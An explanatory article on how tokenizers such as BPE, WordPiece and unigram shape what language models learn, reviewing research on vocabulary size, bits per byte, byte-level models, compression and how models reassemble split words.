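# How tokenization shapes what language models learn

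## How text becomes tokens

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. A network can only do arithmetic on numbers, so in nearly all current models a tokenizer first converts the text into numbers. The tokenizer is a fixed program, separate from the network, that cuts text into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with its position in a list called the vocabulary. Most tokens are subwords, which span several characters and may be a whole word ("the") or part of one ("ing"). Developers normally build the vocabulary before training the model and don't change it afterwards.

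A reader sees ten letters in the word "strawberry", three of them r's. Suppose a tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry", at positions 4821 and 907 of its vocabulary (the numbers are illustrative). The model receives only those two numbers. They don't encode the spelling or length of the pieces, which helps explain models' well-known failures at counting the r's. The numbers are only labels, so 907 is no more similar to 908 than to 60,000, and a developer could shuffle the whole vocabulary before training and get an equally good model.

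### Building a vocabulary by merging

The most common way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and needed a back-off dictionary for everything else. BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair of units until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

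The procedure is short enough to run by hand. The sample code that Sennrich and colleagues printed contains a toy corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as a string of letters plus a mark for the end of the word, written here as a dot (·). Now count the neighbours. The pair l, o occurs 7 times (five in "low", two in "lower"), and w, e occurs 8 times. The pair e, s occurs 9 times, in "newest" and "widest"; s, t and t, · also reach 9, and the code breaks ties in favour of the pair it met first. So e and s become a new unit, "es". Then the count starts afresh on the altered text. Ten rounds give ten merge rules:

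| Rule | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The corpus had ten different letters and the end mark, so the vocabulary now holds 11 + 10 = 21 tokens.

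To segment a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the rules in order of priority. For "lowest", which does not occur in the corpus, rules 1 to 3 turn l, o, w, e, s, t, · into l, o, w, est·, and rules 4 and 5 then give low, est·. A grammarian would choose the same split, but the procedure does not use grammar. "Lower", which does occur in the corpus, becomes four tokens (low, e, r, ·) because its two occurrences were too few to produce any merges specific to it.

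Some vocabulary entries serve only as intermediate steps toward longer tokens. After the ten merges, "es" and "ne" no longer appear as tokens in the toy corpus, since every occurrence has been merged into a longer token. Sennrich and colleagues found a real example in "safeguar", which their training text contained only inside "safeguard". Because the merge rules are ordered, a vocabulary is also easy to shrink. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) notes that cutting off the end of the merge list gives exactly the tokenizer that a shorter training run would have produced. With only the first five rules above, "newest" would become n, e, w, est·.

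### One string, many splits

How a word splits depends on the priority of the rules as well as their content. Under the rules in the table, "nest" becomes n, est·, because e + s comes first and uses up the e. If rules 1 and 6 trade places, n + e applies first and the word becomes ne, s, t, ·, which is four tokens instead of two with the same vocabulary. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, give a simpler example with the string "abcd", which splits into a, bcd if b + c outranks c + d and into ab, cd if the priorities are reversed.

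A vocabulary allows many splits of the same string, and the tokenizer picks one, called the standard segmentation. "Strawberry" has nine gaps between letters, so there are up to 2⁹ = 512 conceivable splits, but a model normally receives only one of them in a given setting. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) gives an example in which the same vocabulary can split "Hello world" into Hell, o, world (token IDs 13586, 137, 255) or H, ello, world (320, 7363, 255). A translation model handles these as completely different inputs.

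Two other methods are widely used. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's BERT model, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the pair that most raises the likelihood of the training text. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it segments a word by taking the longest matching token from the left. Kudo's unigram method instead starts with a vocabulary that is far too large and removes the tokens whose loss lowers the likelihood least. To segment text, it chooses the most probable split.

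### Spaces, bytes and vocabulary size

Before merging, most tokenizers split the text at spaces and similar boundaries, and no merge may cross a split. Sennrich and colleagues did this for efficiency, but it also keeps tokens from spanning several words. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists six recent tokenizers that still split the text by such rules first, including those of DeepSeek-3.2, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. The rules can also determine how digits and spaces are handled. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, Solar Open's tokenizer isolates every digit and preserves runs of spaces. How numbers are split affects arithmetic, and runs of spaces carry meaning in languages like Python.

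SuperBPE, a variant of BPE, lifts the ban on tokens crossing spaces partway through building the vocabulary, so that frequent phrases can become single tokens. The developers of Trinity Large tried it and needed about 29% fewer tokens for English text, but they could not reproduce a gain in the model's performance at the scale of their experiments and returned to ordinary BPE.

Characters outside the vocabulary are a separate problem. Version 13 of the Unicode standard defines 143,859 code points, as the survey *Between words and characters* (2021) notes, and a model would never meet most of them in training. Bytes offer a way out. Computers store text as bytes, of which there are only 256, with one byte for a basic Latin letter and several for characters of most other scripts. Byte-level BPE runs the merging on bytes from the start, so any string whatever has some split, at worst one token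 per byte. Other tokenizers start from characters and use byte tokens only for a character that is missing. (Some models do without merges and read bytes directly.)

Vocabularies have grown a good deal. Kudo gave 16,000 to 32,000 tokens as the usual size in 2018. Recent model documents and tokenizer listings give the following:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 128,000 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
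| Mistral 3 | 131,072 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Qwen 3 | 151,643 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Solar Open | 196,608 | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| GPT-OSS | 199,998 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Llama 4 | 200,000 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Trinity Large | 200,000 | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Gemma 3 | 262,144 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |

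A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, but the model has to store an entry for each token in the vocabulary. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained small models on Polish texts from before 1918, going from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the average token length from 3.34 to 4.21 bytes and cut the number of tokens in the corpus by a fifth. In the smallest model, with 47 million parameters, it would also have raised the token table's share of the parameters from 9.8% to 30.2%. Large models can use large vocabularies because the table takes up a much smaller share of their parameters. In Solar Open, which has 102.6 billion parameters, a table of 196,608 tokens with 4,096 numbers each takes up about 0.8%.

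It is less clear whether there is a best vocabulary size. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on another large Korean model, starts from the roughly 132,500 tokens recommended by a scaling formula from Tao and colleagues, and raises this to 160,000 to account for the large amount of training data. But in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) report that a units error in Tao and colleagues' released code led to one of the vocabulary sizes that Tao and colleagues predicted and tested, so the Tao figures deserve some caution.

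### From index numbers to vectors

The model first looks up each token in its embedding table, which has one row per token. Each row is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Solar Open, and is called the token's embedding. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs; only the later layers mix in information from the surrounding text.

Training then teaches the model to predict the next token. Given tokens 1 to n − 1, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token n. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly, so with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens its loss is log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits per token. Training adjusts all the model's parameters, including the embeddings, to reduce this loss.

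The rows start out as random numbers. Suppose "cat" and "cats" are both single tokens. Two random vectors of length 4,096 have a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions) that is rarely more than a few hundredths from zero, so at the start "cat" is as unrelated to "cats" as it is to "parliament", despite the shared letters. If the two rows become similar, it is because the words appear in similar contexts during training. The same is true of "Cat" with a capital and of " cat" with a leading space, which many tokenizers store as a separate token. If the tokenizer had split "cats" into "cat" and "s", the two words would have shared the row for "cat" from the start of training.

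### Probes and their controls

After training, an embedding may well contain information about spelling that nobody put there. Researchers usually check for it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to answer a question about the model's frozen vectors. Sato and Sasano trained a small network to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half the cases were yes and half were no, so guessing scores 50%.

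A probe's raw score means little without a comparison. If 65% of the test tokens contained an e, a probe could score 65% by always answering yes. A large enough probe can also memorise the right answer for every token it trains on, whatever the vectors contain. Researchers can control for this by giving every token a random vector of the same size, training the same probe again, and testing both versions on tokens left out of training. The score on random vectors comes from the probe or the test set, so only the amount by which the score on the model's vectors exceeds it is evidence about the model.

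Comparing a probe's results with those on random vectors does not rule out every confound. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, and trained embeddings carry information about length, partly because short words tend to be frequent function words. A probe could use length to guess letters from trained embeddings but not from random vectors, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the embeddings encode spelling. Sato and Sasano therefore matched the lengths of the yes and no cases. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, accuracy dropped from 88.0% to 84.0%, so in this case length accounted for a small part of the effect. They also trained a model with whole words as tokens on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, and the probe's accuracy fell to 50.0%, as expected. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may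 or may not use it when it writes.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Loss per token is no basis for comparing two tokenizers. A model with long tokens makes fewer but harder guesses, and its loss per token will be higher even when it predicts the text equally well. The usual substitute is bits per byte: the total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the number of bytes in it. With N tokens and B bytes,

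bits per byte = (N / B) × (loss per token in bits).

The largest model in *Wieszcz-XIX* has a loss of 2.6726 nats per token, which is 3.86 bits after dividing by ln 2. A token covers a little over 3.3 bytes on average, so the loss is 1.149 bits per byte.

The choice of vocabulary doesn't change the byte count, but it does change the score in bits per byte, contrary to the report on those models. Schaeffer and Koyejo demonstrate this with models that have learned nothing. If every token gets the same probability, bits per byte equals tokens per byte times log₂ of the vocabulary size. As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises, but they do not cancel, and on English web text the score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. This happens because BPE has already learned from data which strings are common, and gives them short codes before the model does anything.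 A tokenizer that chops text into blocks of k bytes has learned nothing from data, so an untrained model using it scores exactly 8 bits per byte whatever k is.

They also compared versions of one 24-layer network trained with 85 different tokenizers and found that bits per byte barely correlated with results on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation, on school mathematics, was −0.30. Noise in the benchmark scores may explain some of this weakness, although the least noisy benchmark, a grammar test, had the weakest correlation (+0.02). Bits per byte remains a sound measure of how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, but claims about spelling or arithmetic require direct tests of those skills.

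### What a tokenizer can change

An inductive bias is anything in a model's design or input format that makes it learn some regularities sooner or better than others from the same data. As Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts*, the tokenizer can introduce such a bias because it processes text before the network does, even though large language models are reputed to learn everything from raw text with little inductive bias. The bias can enter both when the tokenizer's vocabulary is chosen and when the tokenizer applies that vocabulary to a text.

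"The effect of tokenization" can mean at least three things, and papers often conflate them. One is that a tokenizer hides information from the model. For example, the model receives "berry" as the number 907, which doesn't contain the word's letters. Anyone with the vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into text, but the model isn't given the list and has to infer its contents from other evidence.

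A tokenizer also makes some things easier to learn. If "berry" always arrives as one unit, the model doesn't have to learn that these five letters belong together, and can use its training to learn what berries are. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tried to isolate this effect by training a model on bytes while marking where subwords begin or end. They then removed the marks at test time to check whether they had only served as hints. The model still benefited from having trained with marks for subword beginnings, which suggests it had learned something lasting from them, but not from marks for subword ends, which reveal part of what comes next.

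Tokenization also affects how computation is spread over the text, because a standard network does about the same amount of work for every token, however much text the token covers. Gigant and colleagues found that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 4.75 bytes per token on English educational web pages, so the same network reading single bytes would need nearly five times as many steps. The spread is also uneven across languages. On a sample of Korean answers, a GPT-OSS token covers 3.45 bytes on average and a Solar Open token 4.69, so GPT-OSS takes about 36% more steps over the same text.

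Many tokenization experiments change several things at once. Writing "strawberry" as "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" exposes the letters, but it also breaks up a familiar unit and gives the model many more steps in which to compute. Any of these changes could explain a better answer. When Singh and Strouse tested how GPT-3.5 adds numbers, they padded some prompts with extra tokens that left the digits grouped as before, to check whether the additional computation explained the gain from regrouping digits.

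## Why splitting text into subwords helps a model learn

A model that reads raw bytes receives every letter of a text, but it usually predicts text less well than a model that reads subwords and uses the same amount of computation. Subwords shorten the sequence, so the model can process more text with the same computation. They also split words at particular points. Either effect could explain the advantage, and researchers have studied both using mathematics and experiments.

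### Tokens on a simple source

Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, used data simple enough that one can calculate the best possible loss. The data come from Markov sources, random processes in which the next character depends only on a fixed number of preceding characters, called the order of the source. Their main example uses only 0s and 1s. With a switching probability of 0.8, each character in the order-1 version differs from the previous one 80% of the time, so a typical stretch might be 0101101001. In the order-2 version, each character differs from the one two places back 80% of the time.

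On either version, the best possible predictor needs −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits per character. A unigram model, which gives each symbol a fixed probability regardless of what came before, needs 1 bit per character because 0s and 1s are equally common.

Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, on the order-2 source. Without a tokenizer, the loss settled at the unigram level, however they varied the number of layers, the embedding size and other settings. With a BPE vocabulary of only 10 tokens, the loss came close to the optimum, in networks with up to 70 times fewer parameters. A network trained this way was still more or less a unigram model, but over tokens instead of characters. Its prediction for the next token hardly changed when they fed it longer stretches of a test sequence.

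To see how a model that ignores context can do so well, take the order-1 source and cut the text into blocks of two. Half of the blocks start with 0 and 80% of these continue with 1, so the block 01 has probability 0.4. So does 10, while 00 and 11 have probability 0.1 each. A unigram model over blocks needs 0.8 × log₂ 2.5 + 0.2 × log₂ 10 = 1.722 bits per block, or 0.861 bits per character. The first character of each block still costs a full bit, because the model ignores the previous block. The second costs only 0.722 bits, because the block frequencies already contain the switching pattern. With blocks of r characters,

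bits per character = (1 + (r − 1) × 0.722) / r.

| Block length r | Tokens in vocabulary | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.791 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.757 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.739 |

On the order-2 source, the first two characters of each block each take a full bit to encode, so blocks of two bring no gain and blocks of four are needed to reach 0.861 bits per character.

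Fixed-length blocks quickly use up a vocabulary. Suppose an order-1 source switches digits only once in a thousand characters, and so produces long runs of the same digit. The optimal loss is 0.0114 bits per character. Getting within a factor of two of that would take blocks of 87 characters, and so 2⁸⁷ (about 10²⁶) tokens, nearly all of which would never occur. A tokenizer that picks frequent strings can use its tokens for the long runs instead. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that about a million tokens are then enough for a tokenizer based on the Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression method. For BPE they prove a weaker result, that the loss is within about twice the optimum, and only for a variant that learns each merge from a fresh portion of the data. They also construct a training text, typical of its source, from which ordinary BPE learns a vocabulary that splits much of any new text into single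 characters.

The same thing happens with real language. According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), a unigram model of English web text needs 4.60 bits per byte if its units are single bytes, and 2.44 if they are the 32,000 subwords of a standard tokenizer. Rajaraman and colleagues found that even when the character model could use the previous character, its loss was higher than that of unigram models over subwords on all five of their datasets. On Wikipedia text its loss was 2.45, compared with 1.55 to 1.84 for unigram models with five ready-made tokenizers. A subword vocabulary therefore lets a model predict text much better before it has learned to use any context.

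Transformers can also learn from context without a tokenizer. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, trained small transformers without one on randomly drawn Markov sources. Given enough training, a network with three layers and a single attention head per layer (the part that brings in information from earlier positions) learned sources up to order 8, the highest they tried. They did not test the switching source, so their results don't overturn the earlier failure, but they do show that it isn't general. Transformers without a tokenizer also learn the order-1 version of the switching source. On that version, a tokenized network of the same architecture got close to the optimum sooner but ended with a slightly higher loss. In these experiments, tokens mostly change how quickly and reliably a network learns.

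### Giving a byte-level model one benefit at a time

Gigant and colleagues looked for the sources of the advantage in real text. They took a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Meta's Llama 3, and gave it one supposed benefit of subwords at a time. Each version trained for 100,000 steps on English educational web pages, and they compared bits per byte on held-out text. In most of the tests they withdrew the benefit after 50,000 steps to see whether the model kept any of it. They had seven hypotheses:

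| Supposed benefit of subwords | Change to the byte-level model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More embedding parameters | Added 71 million parameters of embeddings for short byte strings | Small gain |
| 2. More text for the same compute | Packed four bytes into each position for 50,000 steps | Large gain, which lasted |
| 3. Subword ends reveal what follows | Marked the last byte of each subword | Large gain with the marks, none without them |
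| 4. Boundaries teach useful units | Marked the first byte of each subword | Smaller gain with the marks, part of which lasted |
| 5. Distances counted in subwords | Gave all bytes of a subword the same position number | Some gain, which did not clearly last |
| 6. Loss averaged over subwords | Divided the loss by subwords instead of bytes | Almost no change |
| 7. Predicting whole subwords | Made the model predict the next subword for 50,000 steps | Worse than the baseline |

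The paper reports these results as loss curves, which support a rough ranking but no exact sizes.

The second test packed bytes crudely. The model received the sum of the embeddings of four consecutive bytes and had to predict the first byte of the next four. Addition ignores order, so "stop" and "post" produced the same input. But the model read about four million bytes at each step, while the baseline read about one million with the same computation. When both models went on to ordinary byte-by-byte training, the packed one soon overtook the baseline and stayed ahead. Much of the advantage of subwords therefore comes from reading more text with the same compute. A byte-level model could read as much text with four times the compute, and some byte-level architectures reduce the compute needed by grouping bytes inside the network.

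The first test added as many embedding parameters as a subword model with a vocabulary of 35,000 has in its embedding table. The extra parameters made little difference in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but mattered more in one with 68 million.

### Why subword ends reveal the next letters

The third and fourth tests both mark subword boundaries for the model, but at different moments. Suppose a vocabulary contains "low", "est" and "lower", and a model has just read l, o, w. If the w carries an end mark, the word can't be "lower", because the tokenizer would have kept that in one piece. Where the tokenizer cuts depends on the letters that follow, so the position of a cut contains information about them. Spaces make this leak larger, because tokenizers normally split text before each space. If a byte has no end mark, the next character therefore isn't a space.

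A start mark shows the same split one byte later. In "lowest", it falls on the e, which the model can already see. Start marks certainly leak less about later bytes, and the leak about spaces disappears. Gigant and colleagues say that start marks leak nothing about later bytes, which is slightly too strong because a start mark on the e of "lowe" still rules out "lower".

Leaked information about the next byte cannot explain the lasting gain, because Gigant and colleagues measured it on text without marks. They think end marks left no such gain because the model probably relied on them too much. A start mark reveals much less about the next byte, so the model still has to predict it from the text. The model can learn from the marks how text divides into units, and this remains useful after the marks are removed. The division may be worth learning because English subwords often match meaningful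 parts of words. The gain could be different in languages where they match less often.

Numbering positions by subword gives the model much of the same information, since the number goes up whenever a new subword starts. This numbering helped while it was in use, but Gigant and colleagues found no strong lasting effect after they went back to numbering positions by byte.

### Loss per subword and loss per byte

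A subword model trains on its average loss per subword, while a byte-level model trains on its average loss per byte. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a subword is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, each given everything before it. If the bytes of "low" have probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the subword has probability 1/64 and a loss of 6 bits, the sum of the byte losses (3 + 1 + 2). (This treats the subword "low" and the letters l, o, w as the same event, although the letters could also begin the subword "lower".) The total loss over a whole text is the same either way, so the loss per byte is the loss per subword times the number of subwords per byte, as in the formula for bits per byte.

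Common words have fewer subwords per byte than rare names, so averaging the loss over subwords instead of bytes gives each byte a little more weight in a batch full of common words. If the number of subwords per byte were the same for all text, the two objectives would differ only by a constant factor, and the same model would do best on both. Gigant and colleagues trained a byte-level model on the loss per subword, and it hardly improved.

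Training the model to predict the entire next subword from the last byte of the current one worked worse than training it to predict the next byte. The idea came from multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once and had helped other models with more than a billion parameters.

All these tests changed one thing at a time, so they don't show whether the gains add up. The gains from more text and from better units might overlap or reinforce each other. The interventions were also short, and Gigant and colleagues note that the ranking could change with longer interventions or larger models.

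### Is it all compression?

Since reading more text helped so much, a tokenizer may help mainly by making text shorter. *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2023) proposed a related principle, that the efficiency of a tokenizer's code correlates closely with the performance of the system built on it. *Unpacking Tokenization* (2024) supported the link with compression by showing that a deliberately undertrained tokenizer compressed text less well and that the language models using it performed worse.

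Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Is More Than Compression*, took the opposite approach and built a tokenizer, PathPiece, to compress text as much as possible. According to Gigant and colleagues in *Objective vs. Search* (2026), PathPiece starts with a large vocabulary and removes the tokens whose loss hurts compression least. They report that it compressed text more than BPE but led to worse models. Two other papers summarize the study more mildly. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that it found no relationship between compression and performance, at least in English, and *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* reports that it found a weak trend towards better results with less compression. In none of the three accounts did better compression produce better models.

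The two sets of results may well be compatible. An undertrained tokenizer breaks up common words, so the model loses familiar units as well as compression. PathPiece keeps the compression but chooses different units. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) points out that short sequences can also have a drawback, because a model that processes fewer tokens does less computation on the same text. It also notes that splitting text at spaces makes compression worse, but that developers generally do it anyway because it improves results. Trinity Large's trial of SuperBPE likewise produced shorter sequences but no reproducible gain.

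*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* compressed text much further by using arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first characters, in proportion to the probabilities a small language model gives them, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual first character. It then divides that part among the possible second characters, and so on. Likely characters leave wide intervals, which take few binary digits to identify. The researchers used a small model with 3 million parameters, cut the resulting digits into 8-bit tokens, and trained larger models on them. Each token covered 5.49 bytes of text on average, compared with 4.28 for a standard subword.

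Compression isn't the whole benefit, because these larger models learned nothing and gave all tokens the same probability at every size up to 2 billion parameters. One possible reason is that near-perfect compression removes the patterns from a text and leaves something close to random noise. That isn't the only reason, because training also failed when the researchers replaced the small model with fixed byte frequencies, which compressed the text by a factor of only 1.73. The coding procedure itself seems to be too hard to learn. A network given the compressed version reproduced 76.98% of the original bytes correctly, compared with 76.86% for a network that predicted the bytes without seeing it.

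The researchers then restarted the coder after every 16 bits and made each 16-bit window a single token, from a vocabulary of 65,536. A given token now always stood for the same string, and the models could learn. They beat byte-level models at every size, but not the subword models. With 2 billion parameters, they reached 0.94 bits per byte, against 0.87 with subwords, even though better compression, at about 5.3 bytes per token, meant the model had trained on nearly 140 billion bytes of text and the subword model on only 112 billion.

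The window method can split the same word differently each time it appears. In one example sentence, "elephants" occurs three times. The subword tokenizer always splits it into "elephant" and "s". The window method splits it into "ele", "pha" and "nts" the first time and "eleph" and "ants" the second, and the third time its first "e" shares a token with the end of "Asian". The model would have to learn separately that each of these sequences refers to the same animal. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency explains at least part of the remaining gap.

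Within their own method, they also separated the effect of the kind of token from the effect of the amount of text. In a model with 25 million parameters, using one 16-bit token for each window instead of two 8-bit tokens improved the result from 1.472 to 1.251 bits per byte. Part of this gain could come from reading twice as much text in the same number of tokens. With the amount of text held equal, the model still reached 1.287, so 84% of the gain came from the tokens themselves. Compression therefore matters a good deal, because it lets a model read more text for the same compute, but it helps only if the tokens still form patterns that a network can learn.

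### What a place in the vocabulary is worth

The studies so far compared whole tokenizers or ways of reading text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a single vocabulary entry. If "hello" is a token, a model predicts it in one step. If it isn't, the model might have to predict "he" and then "llo". The paper estimated how much having the token changes the probability that the model gives to the string "hello".

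A perfect model would give "hello" the same probability whether the tokenizer made it one token or two, because the choice of tokenizer doesn't change how often people write it. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would give a one-token string a probability of 1/32,000 and a two-token string the square of that. The difference in log-probability is ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Trained models fall somewhere in between, and Lesci and colleagues set out to find where.

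Lesci and colleagues estimated how leaving a string out of the vocabulary affects the log-probability a model gives it. Comparing strings inside the vocabulary with strings outside it would give the wrong answer, because BPE adds strings that are frequent, and models predict frequent strings better anyway. Training a second model without the token would be a fairer comparison, but too expensive to repeat for thousands of tokens. Instead, they used the fact that BPE adds tokens in order and the developer decides more or less arbitrarily where to stop. They ran BPE up to 320,000 tokens and gave their model only the first 32,000. The strings ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but the model receives the first as one token and the second in pieces. If the average log-probability changes smoothly with rank and then drops suddenly at the cutoff, the drop is the effect of being left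 out. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The estimate came from a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff, excluding those that were part of a longer token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72 nats, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside it. The difference of 2.88 nats means that being in the vocabulary made a string about 18 times as probable in the contexts where it occurred. With WordPiece, the effect reached 2.51 nats. The model's predictions also varied much less across contexts for strings inside the vocabulary.

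A smaller vocabulary of 8,000 tokens gave a smaller effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest this is because strings near this earlier cutoff are more common, so the model gets more practice predicting them in pieces. This fits with Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran's finding that the data needed to learn token frequencies grew roughly in proportion to the vocabulary. Giving a string its own token helps the model predict it, but the model also has to see that token often enough.

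The effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, as one would expect from a model moving away from uniform guessing. More surprisingly, it then slowly grew again while the model's predictions kept improving. Larger models showed a smaller effect, about 1 nat at 850 million parameters, which still makes a string 2.7 times as probable. But the effect differed little between 340 million and 850 million parameters, and even in the largest model it did not appear to shrink with further training.

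These are averages for strings near the cutoff, in fairly small models of English. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the same effect could put some languages at a disadvantage, because a shared tokenizer often splits their words into more pieces, but they did not test this. They trained no model larger than 850 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in the much larger models people use today.

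## How models put split words back together, and where rare words fail

The tokenizer of Meta's open Llama 2 models splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern. None of the four pieces means north or east, but the model usually handles such words. The example comes from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). Researchers use the term "detokenization" for turning the pieces back into a word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who used it for what the first layers of their model do with multi-token and compound words.

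A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it in every layer. Attention first brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The models in this section read from left to right, so the vector at "n" can't contain information about the later piece "astern". Only the last piece's vector can draw on the whole word, and most researchers have studied that vector.

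### One vector at the last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether the model's vector at the last token distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier, which labelled each vector according to the four most similar vectors in its training set, did little better than chance in the first layers and reached 89% in layer 13 of 32. It reached only 61% when it used the second-to-last token. The tokens up to that point also occur together regularly, so the higher accuracy depends on the word being complete, not just on the sequence being familiar.

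To find out which word a vector stands for, the researchers took words that have their own token and fed them to the model in pieces, for example "cats" as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked which entry in the embedding table best matched the vector at "ts". The correct match was the embedding of "cats". They repeated the test with typos made by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, because a typo usually makes the tokenizer split the word.

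Words that the tokenizer really does split have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece and inserted it in place of X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The model passed if it wrote out the whole word. From the one vector for "unhappiness", for instance, it had to produce un, h and appiness. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

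| Input | Recovered in the best layers | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, artificially split | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that the tokenizer splits | 64% | 77.4% |

The last column is a lenient measure because it uses the best layer for each word. But with 32,000 entries in the vocabulary, a wrong vector would rarely match the right word by chance.

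Recovering the whole word depends on the feed-forward networks. Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into stem and suffix and looked for layers in which the feed-forward network added something resembling the whole word to the vector at the suffix. This happened in about 5% of layers. Removing these additions cut the recovery rate from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. They also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones.

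The combined vector can replace the word's separate pieces. Kaplan and colleagues gave the multi-token words in a set of Wikipedia articles new vocabulary entries based on these vectors, and kept the model frozen. Its accuracy in predicting the next token fell only from 52.2% to 51.9%. When the entries were made by averaging the embeddings of the pieces, accuracy fell to 47.3%, so the combined vector contains information that the average lacks.

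Feucht and colleagues studied what disappears from the vector in the meantime. They trained linear probes to identify the token at a position and the tokens up to three places before it. At the last token of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the earlier pieces and for the last piece itself. Accuracy also dropped for names like "Star Wars", which suggests that the model handles a split word much like a familiar phrase. The pieces aren't lost altogether, since Kaplan and colleagues' model could still write them out from the word's vector, but a linear probe can no longer read them there directly.

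This erasure doesn't identify words reliably. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the units that Llama 2 treats as words, they found under 2% of the multi-token words in their texts. On Wikipedia, 44.9% of the units they found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama 3.

### How attention and the feed-forward network divide the work

Probes show what information a vector contains but not how it got there. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated this by moving information between runs of the model. They measured success by comparing the last piece's vector, near the end of the network, with the model's vector for the unsplit word. In Llama 2, splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gives a similarity of 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gives only 0.48. The last piece is the same in both words, so the difference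 must come from the first piece, through attention.

They copied the output of one attention layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run and let the model finish, and the result resembled "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word to assemble, a comparable swap closed only about 6% of the gap.

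The result was the opposite for pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" (split as fo, lder), which succeeds, and "food" (split as fo, od), which fails. Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece. In longer words, the middle pieces pass the signal along. Closing 80% of the gap took the layers up to layer 2 for two-piece words and up to layer 6 for six-piece words.

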